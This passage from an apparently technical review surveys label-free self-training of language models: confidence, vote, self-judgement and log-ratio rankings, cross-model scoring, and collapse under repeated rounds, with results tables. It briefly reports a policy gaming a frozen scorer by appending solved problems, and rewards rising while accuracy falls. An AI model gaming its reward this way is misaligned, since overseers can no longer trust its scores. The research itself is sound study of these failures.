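| None | 41.17 | 14.46 |
| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.11 | 18.08 |
| Supervised training on majority answers | 56.71 | 16.96 |
| ScPO | 63.91 | 19.72 |
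| Pairs from the answer key | 64.29 | 20.32 |

ScPO came within a point of training with the answer key. It also beat supervised training on majority answers, which suggests that the rejected responses and the margin weighting helped. The weighting added 2.5 points on GSM8K in the first round.

Prasad and colleagues did use some labels, choosing their settings and best checkpoints on about 800 held-out problems with known answers from each dataset. One round of ScPO raised the accuracy of a single greedy response on GSM8K to 61.03%, higher than the untrained model reached with a vote over eight responses. Training must therefore have taught the model something beyond the outcome of the vote, possibly how to set out and finish an answer.

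Unlike a raw log-probability, a vote share can be compared between prompts, so a minimum vote share can be used to discard doubtful groups. On MATH, a 10% threshold left 6,700 pairs, in which the chosen responses were right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. A 50% threshold left 1,800 pairs with a gap of 57 points, and a 70% threshold left 700 pairs with a gap of 68. Accuracy after one round was highest with the 50% threshold, at 17.36%, compared with 15.44% at 10% and 14.76% at 70%.

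The drawback of this filter is that it concentrates training on problems the model can mostly solve. Only about a quarter of the original MATH problems had a clear majority answer. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training with ScPO on the test puzzles without their solutions raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B Instruct from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

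Voting needs more responses per prompt than confidence ranking does. Two responses always tie, since they either agree or get one vote each. Voting also needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, so it doesn't work directly for essays or advice.

### Asking the model about its own response

A vote gives the same score to every response with the same answer, however good or bad the reasoning. This matters most in multiple-choice tests, where faulty reasoning can easily land on the right option. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* describes a method called CORE-PO that asks the model to judge the reasoning as well. The score is the product of two P(True) values, one for the reasoning $r$ and one for the answer $a$ given that reasoning:

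$$S(r, a) = P(\text{True} \mid x, r)\; P(\text{True} \mid x, r, a)$$

The program samples five responses per question, scores them and trains with DPO, sampling new responses as the policy changes. The table compares CORE-PO with a re-implementation of ScPO. Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the figures are accuracy with greedy decoding.

| Test | Untrained | ScPO | CORE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
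| GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 84.5 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.4 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 22.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| CRUX (predicting a program's output) | 34.8 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles) | 7.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

CORE-PO did better than ScPO on five of the six tests, including the last two, which were not used in training. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two methods tied on the hardest MATH problems, and CORE-PO led by 3.2 points on GPQA. ScPO raised this model's GSM8K score by only 1.5 points, compared with nearly 23 for the base model. An instruction-tuned model can already answer such questions, so it has much less room to improve.

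A further experiment added self-judgement to training with an answer key. On ARC-Challenge, rewarding only correct answers raised answer accuracy from 84.5% to 87.4%, but the share of responses with correct reasoning, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini, fell from 79.2% to 73.6%. The model had started to discuss every option at length and made mistakes about some of them. In one example it correctly answered that water freezes at 0 °C but called 32 °F the boiling point. An answer key doesn't check reasoning, and adding the model's confidence in its reasoning to the reward raised the scores to 88.3% for answers and 81.9% for reasoning.

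The model's self-judgement comes from the same weights as its response, however, so a model that believes a false fact will probably approve an answer that repeats it. Training with CORE-PO also made the model more overconfident. On ARC-Challenge, its average confidence in its reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of correct reasoning rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. P(True) may also have only a limited advantage for ranking, since its pair accuracy was only about 3 points higher than that of length-normalised probability in Taubenfeld and colleagues' comparison.

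In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied a similar score to a wider range of tasks. Their method, Implicit Preference Optimization, is unrelated to the identity preference optimization loss, which has the same initials. They ask the model whether a response is correct or suitable, and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the better response the higher score 77.7% of the time. This fell to 49.8% when the same model instead graded responses with whole numbers up to 5, largely because both responses often got the same grade, which almost never happens with probabilities.

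The wording of the question has a large effect. Garg and colleagues used separate prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety, chosen by an automated search for the most effective ones. When they assigned the prompts at random, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 57.9% on safety and from 56.2% to 21.5% on mathematics. The last figure is far below chance, so the wrong question reversed most of the rankings. Even with the right prompt, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 88.1% on mathematics, while an older one with 8 billion scored 55.0%. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better judge of mathematics, so the scores may partly reflect differences in style between the paired solutions.

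For training, they sampled four responses to each of 4,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 500 questions from each test.

| Test | Untrained | "Yes" probability | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 29.8 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.4 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 68.0 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
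| MMLU (knowledge) | 35.8 | 37.6 | 41.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 40.1 | 39.2 | 31.7 |

The average of the five scores rose from 50.8 to 54.4, slightly above the reward model's 53.1. Each result comes from a single run, and with 500 questions per test, differences of 2 points could easily be noise. The clearest gain is the 10 points in chat, where responses can't be ranked by majority vote.

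### The trace of earlier preference training

A model that has been through DPO offers another score, the log-ratio between its probability for a response and that of its reference model:

$$S_{\mathrm{ratio}}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward from the derivation of DPO, without the term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. It can reverse a confidence ranking. Suppose preference training raised a long response's log-probability from −300 to −290 and lowered a short one's from −20 to −22. The short response is still far more probable, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the long one scores 1.0 and the short one −0.2. Rare wording lowers a response's probability both before and after training, so most of its effect cancels when the log-probabilities are subtracted.

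Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this score in a method called DICE. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, paired the highest scorer with the lowest and trained with DPO. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a Llama-3 8B model. Asking the same models to grade their responses from 0 to 5 gave smaller gains, with win rates of 14.14% and 21.80% after two rounds.

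DICE's ranking depends indirectly on external labels, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as working without external feedback. Both models had already trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Before that training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so every response would have scored zero. The score measures how training on those labels changed the policy, and DICE uses it to rank new responses. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system, although Chen and colleagues call them human preferences. The full method also uses external labels directly, by mixing some of the original pairs into the training data.

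The log-ratio seems to label new responses well. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, it agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Training further on the old pairs worked poorly compared with labelling new responses. Zephyr's win rate was 13.40% after one round of it and 4.96% after two.

Biases also carry over, and in the first round the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a penalty for each character, set to make the average lengths nearly equal. In a test on Zephyr without the old pairs, the win rate after one round was 13.32% without the penalty, 18.88% with it and 14.40% with a penalty twice as large. The length correction therefore accounts for most of the gain in that round. Some of the result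 may also reflect tuning, because they chose $\beta$ by its performance on AlpacaEval 2 itself.

Ranking responses by this score can improve a model trained on a small set of labels. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a Mistral-7B model on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate from 7.58% to 9.03%. The model then ranked its own responses to about 58,000 new prompts by their log-ratio, in three rounds, and its win rate reached 15.39%. Its average response grew from 1,802 to 2,884 characters over those rounds.

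### A second model

Other models can supply information that the policy lacks, as long as they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests this using agreement between answers. Training a policy on those of its own solutions that matched its majority answer raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.5 points. Selecting solutions that matched the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 points gained by selecting with the correct answers. The policy was trained on the selected solutions with supervised learning, so the experiment doesn't test agreement as a way to build preference pairs.

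Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, used a second model's token probabilities instead, which also works for tasks without a short final answer. The policy writes a response, and a frozen model from another family, called the verifier, computes how probable each token is. The score is the familiar average log-probability with a different scorer. If the reward is the sum of the verifier's log-probabilities, the solution of the KL-penalised goal is

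$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ver}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ver}}$ is the verifier. Take the earlier model with three responses at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the verifier gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ the new probabilities are 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13, so the second response overtakes the first. Sharpening with the model's own probabilities can never do that. If the two models share a mistake, though, they reinforce it.

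One experiment changed only the scorer. In every run, the policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, trained with GRPO instead of DPO. Two other language models judged its answers to 805 prompts.

| Scorer | Win rate against the untrained policy | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The policy's own base model | 63.0% | 25.2% |
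| Gemma model from another family | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The random network shows that part of the improvement did not depend on the quality of the scores. The model's own probabilities added about 7 points against the untrained policy, and the second model added another 7. Against the instruction-tuned version, the model's own probabilities added only about 2 points, and the second model added about 9 more.

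The gains were smaller for policies that had already been instruction-tuned, which won 52.5% and 53.3% of comparisons with their earlier versions. In the direct comparison with DPO trained on preference labels, Gorbett and Shirazi's model won 44.0% of the time, although they write that their method matches it.

A verifier's probabilities, like the policy's own, measure how typical a text is, so the method can pull the policy towards the verifier's style. It can also fail to remove fluent errors. When asked for the capital of Australia, one trained model correctly answered Canberra, but falsely added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. The untrained model had given only the correct answer. An averaged score may encourage this kind of padding.

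### A hint in the prompt

Extra context can serve a similar purpose to a second model. In *G-Zero*, one model (the Proposer) writes questions and hints, and another (the Generator) answers each question with and without the hint. The answer written with the hint is always preferred. For the pens problem, the hint might be to work out the total number of pens first. The Generator might then reach 29 with the hint and 15 without it, which gives a correct pair even if 15 is its most common answer and a vote or confidence ranking would have chosen it.

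The method depends on a good hint. A hint to subtract the 7 pens first would reverse the pair. A useless hint would leave the two answers equally good on average, so the label would be no better than chance. The Proposer starts as a copy of the same base model, so a hint can bring out knowledge that the Generator didn't use, but it can't supply facts that neither model has.

The Proposer learns to write hints that make the Generator's unaided answer $a$ less likely. For a question $q$ and a hint $h$, its reward is based on

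$$\delta = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

A large $\delta$ means the hint would change the answer, but not necessarily improve it, so a misleading hint can score as highly as a helpful one. The accompanying proof that training improves the Generator assumes that few labels are wrong.

| Model and test | Untrained | After one round | After two rounds |
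|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.94 | 9.07 | 8.47 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 7.19 | 11.36 | 12.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.12 | 23.88 | 27.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.63 |

Qwen improved at competition mathematics and Llama at chat, but neither improved much at both. AIME has 30 problems a year, so Qwen's gain of 5.2 points means it solved between one and two more problems per attempt. Qwen averaged 34.96 over all tests when trained on only the half of the pairs with the smallest $\delta$, 34.65 when trained on every pair, and 34.04 when trained on the half with the largest $\delta$. One suggested reason is that hints with a large $\delta$ may give away the answer, so the model learns the content of the hint instead of a better approach.

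The table below compares the alternatives with ranking by the model's own token probabilities. It lists what each method requires in addition to sampling a group of responses and training on the pairs.

| Signal | Source of information | Extra cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the policy | one scoring pass per response | prefers short, repetitive or familiar text |
| Agreement on the answer | the policy's answers across many samples | a larger group and a way to extract answers | chooses the commonest mistake and ignores the reasoning |
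| Probability of "true" or "yes" | the policy's judgement of a finished response | one pass per response and a well-chosen question | approves errors the policy believes; sensitive to the question's wording |
| Log-ratio to a reference model | earlier preference labels | two passes per response and an initial set of labelled pairs | repeats biases in those labels, such as a liking for length |
| Second model's probability | another model's training | memory for that model and one pass per response | prefers that model's style and keeps shared mistakes |
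| Answer with a hint over answer without | the policy with extra context | writing the hints and training the model that writes them | chooses the worse answer when the hint misleads |

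## What happens when the model keeps training on its own rankings

A developer can build confidence-ranked pairs once or many times. In a single offline round, the original model generates all the responses, a frozen copy scores them, and the policy trains on a fixed set of pairs. In repeated rounds, the updated policy generates new responses, ranks them by its new probabilities, and trains on the resulting pairs.

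The power rule can be used to estimate roughly how much this choice matters. When the reward is sequence log-probability, an optimal round multiplies the reference model's distribution by the scorer's distribution raised to the power $1/\beta$. After $k$ such rounds, the policy is the original model's distribution raised to a power that depends on which models stay frozen.

| Scorer | Reference model | Exponent after k rounds | Three rounds, β = 1 | Three rounds, β = 0.1 |
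|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | original model | 1 + 1/β | 2 | 11 |
| original model | latest policy | 1 + k/β | 4 | 31 |
| latest policy | original model | 1 + 1/β + … + 1/βᵏ | 4 | 1,111 |
| latest policy | latest policy | (1 + 1/β)ᵏ | 8 | 1,331 |

The earlier model gives its three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising these to the power of 2, 4 or 8 and renormalizing puts 66%, 87% or 98% of the probability on the top response, respectively. At $\beta = 0.1$, updating the scorer makes far more difference than updating the reference model.

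Raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order, so in this theory the updated policy ranks any two responses as the original did. Real training can change the order because all prompts share the same weights, and an update on one prompt changes the probabilities on others. A ranking that was right in the first round can therefore be wrong in the third.

### One turn of the loop after another

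Suppose a model writes eight responses to the pens problem. Five subtract first and reach 15, and three reach 29. If the model also gives the mistaken method higher probabilities, the ranking is likely to put a 15 at the top and a 29 at the bottom. DPO then makes the model more likely to subtract first on this problem and, to some extent, on similar ones.

In the next round, perhaps seven of the eight responses answer 15, with higher scores than before. The one that still answers 29 is now unusual and scores low, so it becomes the rejected response. A few rounds later, all eight answer 15 and differ only in wording, so training favors whatever else raises the score, such as brevity or repetition. Average confidence and agreement between responses rise throughout, so a developer who watches only these measures sees steady improvement.

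*Temperature, Not Knowledge* measured a milder form of this over five rounds. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers, with supervised learning and no ranking. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. In a single run that trained on only the more confident half of its answers, the model became even more overconfident. These results suggest that high confidence can become a worse guide to correctness while overall accuracy looks stable, though the test compares confidence across questions and doesn't measure pair accuracy.

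### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues ran the most thorough study of long training on a model's own confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. With majority voting as the reward, the model at first improved as fast as one trained with the answer key, and sometimes faster. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

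They then varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and group size for five rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the settings that had helped most, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually and lasted longest. Raw probability led to very short answers, as expected from its length bias, while average token entropy and average log-probability led to repetitive padding. He and colleagues suggest length normalisation as a likely remedy for the short answers, but their average log-probability reward already includes it and still led to repetition.

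How soon training collapsed varied widely between models. With majority voting, the Llama-3.1-8B base model collapsed by step 40 and the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had first been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 didn't collapse during the run. Larger models weren't always more stable, since Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

### Training on one problem at a time

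To see whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes over each problem, the greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct did not change. The outcome depended mostly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

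He and colleagues' convergence theorem describes the same tendency for majority voting. It assumes that the most common answer to a problem never changes and that every update makes real progress towards it. The probability of that answer then approaches 1, and the remaining probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step once it is small. In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in its original majority answer, and their relative probabilities are the same as before training. In a check on four problems, the most common answer started with a probability of 7% to 15% and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps. For other confidence rewards, they only sketch a proof, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty.

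The theorem does not describe whole training runs, because it assumes that the most common answer to a problem never changes from wrong to right. Under that assumption, a trained model could never beat the original model's majority vote. In another of their experiments, two Qwen2.5-Math models did beat it after training with majority voting on a small set of competition problems. The trained models' single responses were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time, compared with 37.3% and 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained models. The most common answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some problems.

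The likely reason is that training on one problem affects the others. He et al. trained the model on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-reward responses were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. This evidence is limited, because those two problems had also improved in the 25-problem study and so were already known to respond well to sharpening. Still, the result means that a rise in accuracy doesn't prove the training labels were right.

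### What carries over to preference pairs

All of these runs used online reinforcement learning with a numerical reward rather than preference pairs, and the policy kept generating new responses as it trained. The figure of 1,000 steps therefore can't be used to predict what happens with DPO.

The size of the reward matters in these runs, unlike with hard labels. If the reward is raw probability and one response in a group of eight is far more probable than the others, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, which pushes the model strongly towards that one response. A DPO pair made from the top and bottom of the same group starts with the same weight as any other pair. DPO's loss also includes a reference model, whereas most of these runs had no KL penalty.

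Training on preference pairs should push the model in the same direction as using the score as a reward, because the score ranks the responses the same way in both cases. If the highest-scoring response in a group is short or repetitive, it becomes the chosen response. The theorem doesn't apply directly here, since it covers only majority voting, and He and colleagues didn't test the answer-span score that van Niekerk and colleagues used.

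In a single offline round, all responses come from the original model, so strange text that the policy learns to write later can't enter the pairs. However, fixed labels don't prevent overtraining. In one extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, labelled them once by majority vote and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The training reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. Each update used a single problem, which is much noisier than usual. Still, a developer who makes many passes over one set of confidence-ranked pairs has reason to check accuracy during training.

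In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) provide closer evidence on repeated DPO. They first trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 human-written examples. In each of two further rounds, the model wrote five responses per prompt, ranked them by the log-ratio of each response's probabilities under the current and initial models, and trained to prefer the top response to the bottom one. Because the score was this ratio rather than raw probability, the first ranking reflected what the model had learned from the human examples. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

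| Training | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ranking | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Self-ranking with extra penalty | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Ranking with external labels | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Before the first round, Llama-3 scored 80.24 and Llama-2 scored 49.35. Plain self-ranking hardly changed Llama-3's score but lowered Llama-2's by more than 9 points in two rounds. On the same schedule, external labels from a reward model and the tasks' own answers raised Llama-2's score by 10 points, so the weaker model's rankings caused its decline, not repeated DPO in itself.

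### Why training on more problems can be worse

Standard theories of sharpening treat each prompt separately, so they can explain why a model becomes sure of a wrong answer, but not why it would end up giving the same answer to every problem or why this would depend on the number of problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation based on parameters that affect many problems at once.

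In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only the answer to that problem, while $v$ shifts all the answers in the same direction. In a language model, $v$ could represent a tendency to use a particular format, give a particular number or answer briefly. The coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly $v$ affects each answer.

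Training rewards agreement with a majority vote over three sampled answers. If $p$ is the probability of plus, the average push on $z$ is proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Training pushes the model toward whichever answer is already more likely. The push is strongest when that answer has a probability of about 0.79, and weakens as the model becomes certain.

Suppose half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, so that their pushes on $v$ cancel. If random noise then moves $v$ slightly towards plus, undecided problems that lean towards plus push harder and those that lean towards minus push less, so the shift grows. Once most problems have settled on an answer, the effect reverses and the shared bias stops growing.

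Whether the bias takes over depends on how long the problems stay undecided. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only a $1/N$ share of the training signal, but $v$ receives a push from every problem. More problems therefore mean slower individual learning and more time for the shared bias to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

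Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial nudge, $a$ is how strongly the model favours one answer to each problem at the start, and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting probability of about 0.62 for the favoured answer, the critical number of problems was about 536. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut it to less than a quarter. Well above the critical number, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the majority-vote reward rose to nearly 1. If the model's answers started out confident enough, no number of problems caused collapse.

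Experiments with a small Transformer, trained to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three, gave some support for the mechanism. One version had no parameter that could push all the answers the same way, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back caused collapse, and in the ordinary version collapse became more common as the number of problems increased. The theory predicted individual cases poorly, though. One network should not have collapsed, given its starting state, but did in 17 of 42 runs.

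Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) did, on a small scale. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions, with agreement among the model's own answers as the reward, and the model ended up giving the same letter for most of the questions. Single letters make a shared bias unusually easy to learn, so the effect may be weaker for written-out solutions.

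With confidence-ranked pairs, the shared parameter may shift without a random nudge. If the score favours brevity, the chosen response tends to be shorter across prompts, so these pairs all push the policy in the same direction from the first update. This is an inference from Ding's model, which has no such built-in bias, but it would fit the short answers He and colleagues saw with raw probability.

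### Fewer different responses

Sharpening can raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance of success within many attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on six problems out of ten. On the other four, it gives the right answer 20% of the time, and its most likely answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 44%, but with 16 attempts per problem it would find the right answer at least once about 99% of the time. If training puts all the probability on the most likely answers, single-attempt accuracy rises to 60%, but the success rate with 16 attempts falls to 60% too, because the model never gives the right answer to the other four problems.

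If the model stopped writing some correct responses, that would hurt anyone who samples many responses and checks them with a test or a proof checker. It would also make further training less effective, even with an answer key, because a program can't reward a correct response that the model no longer writes.

Responses can also lose variety under other rewards. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that responses became steadily more alike in meaning and style during ordinary reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) links such losses to accuracy gains that stop early. However, He et al. saw the policy's entropy fall faster with majority voting than with the answer key. The experiments on confidence ranking rarely report success over many attempts, so the size of this loss for preference pairs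 is unknown.

Repeated rounds also run short of different responses to rank, and a higher temperature restores variety only at the price of more broken text.

### Remedies that slow or limit collapse

Freezing the scorer stops errors in one round from changing the scores in the next. But if the policy keeps writing new responses, it can learn to exploit the frozen scorer. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, it did this by appending solved problems to its responses. A frozen scorer is therefore safest when the responses are frozen too, as in a single offline round, and when training stops before the policy overfits to them.

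A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps in the majority-voting runs of He and colleagues, and made training more erratic. A much larger weight might work better. In the power-rule table, when the scorer is updated but the reference model is still the original, the exponent settles at $\beta/(\beta - 1)$ if $\beta$ is above 1 and grows without limit otherwise. For $\beta = 2$ it settles at 2, but an exponent that low also allows little improvement.

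In the CREAM experiments, the extra penalty discouraged the policy from separating the two responses too far. It kept Llama-2 from losing 8 more points in the second round, though the model still ended slightly below its starting point. Such a penalty can limit the damage from wrong labels without detecting them.

A bonus for varied answers is another form of regularisation. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, all runs collapsed with a bonus 20% below a predicted threshold, and none did with a bonus about 20% above it. The survey reports that in reinforcement learning for reasoning more generally, a fixed entropy weight isn't enough to prevent collapse. Even a bonus that prevents collapse to a single answer may not preserve accuracy. In Ding's Transformer, a bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but it settled on another rule unrelated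 to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

**Smaller training sets.** He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs for sizes from 32 to 512 with three random seeds and got the same result. This fits Ding's theory, while He et al. suggest that the model memorises a small set without changing its general behaviour.

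They also selected 32 problems on which almost every majority vote was wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet it still improved on two of the competition benchmarks. The labels can't have taught it the correct solutions, so the improvement more plausibly came from a general habit such as finishing answers in the expected format. He and colleagues cite this as an explanation for early gains from this kind of training.

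A small set of prompts is therefore a reasonable choice for adapting a model to a particular collection of questions, but it gives up the main attraction of label-free training, which is that a developer could use as many prompts as they like. Smaller groups of responses also helped. With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps for groups of 32 and within 220 for groups of 16, but groups of up to 8 completed the whole pass through the data without collapse.

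**Consistency between successive rankings.** CREAM ranks each group twice, with the current model and with the model from the round before. It compares the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if they agree on every pair of responses and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau + 1)/2$ over all prompts, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = C\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

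This is the soft-label loss from earlier, with $C$ as the target probability.

By the second round, CREAM had improved Llama-3 by about 3 points and Llama-2 by about 1 point. Its rankings were also more stable than those of plain self-ranking, with a consistency rate of 0.92 between the last two models, compared with 0.46. $C$ is a single average for the whole round, so it softens every label equally, although Wang, He and colleagues describe the method as learning less from unreliable pairs.

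Two rankings can agree and still be wrong. Even with CREAM, the model's rankings matched the true labels at most about 70% of the time. A bias towards short responses would produce nearly the same order in every round, so $C$ would be close to 1 and CREAM would train on that order almost as strongly as ordinary DPO. The check is therefore better suited to random errors than to stable biases. Comparing the model's ranking with an external reward model's adds new information. In a one-round test, this raised Llama-2's average score from 48.8 to 50.2 but made almost no difference to Llama-3.

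**Early stopping.** Since accuracy often rises before it falls, a developer can keep the best checkpoint. That checkpoint is hard to identify because the confidence score keeps rising through the collapse, and the timing of the collapse varies too much for a fixed rule. In one deliberately aggressive setting, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Under plain self-ranking, Llama-2 performed best before the first round.

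He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training with true labels. They say that measuring this step needs no reference answers. But they define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards from the answer key, so measuring it does require the answers. Without labels, a developer can still watch for shorter responses, repeated phrases and the same answer to unrelated prompts. These signs reveal crude failures, but detecting a gradual drift towards fluent mistakes requires a small labelled test set. The test set helps the developer choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't correct any of the training pairs.

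### Buying a few true labels

True labels can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong labels cause performance to collapse in majority-vote training. Vote accuracy fell steadily before the collapse. When the researchers used the answer key to remove every problem where the majority vote was wrong, training stayed stable.

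Leaving out all the errors requires an answer for every problem, so they looked for the problems on which an answer would help most. Their measure is the distance between the advantages that GRPO would compute from the true answer and those it computes from the majority vote:

$$s = \|A_{\mathrm{true}} - A_{\mathrm{vote}}\|$$

Suppose five of eight responses to the pens problem say 15 and three say 29. The vote gives the responses with 15 an advantage of 0.77 and those with 29 an advantage of −1.29. The correct answer is 29, so the true advantages have the opposite signs, and the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7. If no response had reached 29, the true advantages would all be 0 and the distance would be 2.8. A label helps more when the group already contains the right answer, because it then gives the model a correct response to learn from as well as removing a mistake.

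The method, called CARE, can't calculate this distance before it has the label, so it trains two small classifiers on the labels it already has. One estimates whether a vote is right, using the model's internal activations, the response lengths and the spread of answers. The other estimates the distance for problems whose votes look unreliable. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable, requests labels for the doubtful problems with the largest predicted distance, and drops the rest.

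The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 base models. In the middle two rows, the program obtained ground-truth answers for 20% of the problems.

| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| CARE with 20% true answers | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
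| All true answers | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Random labels gave no benefit as long as the remaining problems kept their votes. CARE closed most of the gap to full supervision for the smallest and largest models, and just over half of it for the 4B model. With a 40% budget, the smallest model matched full supervision.

Part of this gain comes from discarding data. In another comparison, the researchers used the answer key to find the problems with the largest true distances, bought labels for those and kept the votes for the rest. This method did worse than CARE for all three models, averaging 22.76, 34.95 and 39.51, even though it selected problems using information that CARE didn't have. It probably did worse in part because it left wrong votes in the training data. The random method's results also improved when it trained only on the labels it bought.

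In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers in every round stopped the sharpening and left the model underconfident, but its accuracy on the separate test stayed at about 57%. The reference answers were to trivia questions and the test covered other subjects, so there was little reason to expect the knowledge to transfer.

Nobody has tried CARE with confidence-ranked pairs, but the adaptation is simple. For a prompt with a purchased answer, the program would pair a correct response with an incorrect one and ignore their confidence scores. If none of the sampled responses were correct, it would need to sample more or use an outside worked solution as the chosen response. It would keep the confidence ranking for prompts that look reliable and drop doubtful prompts that have no purchased answer.
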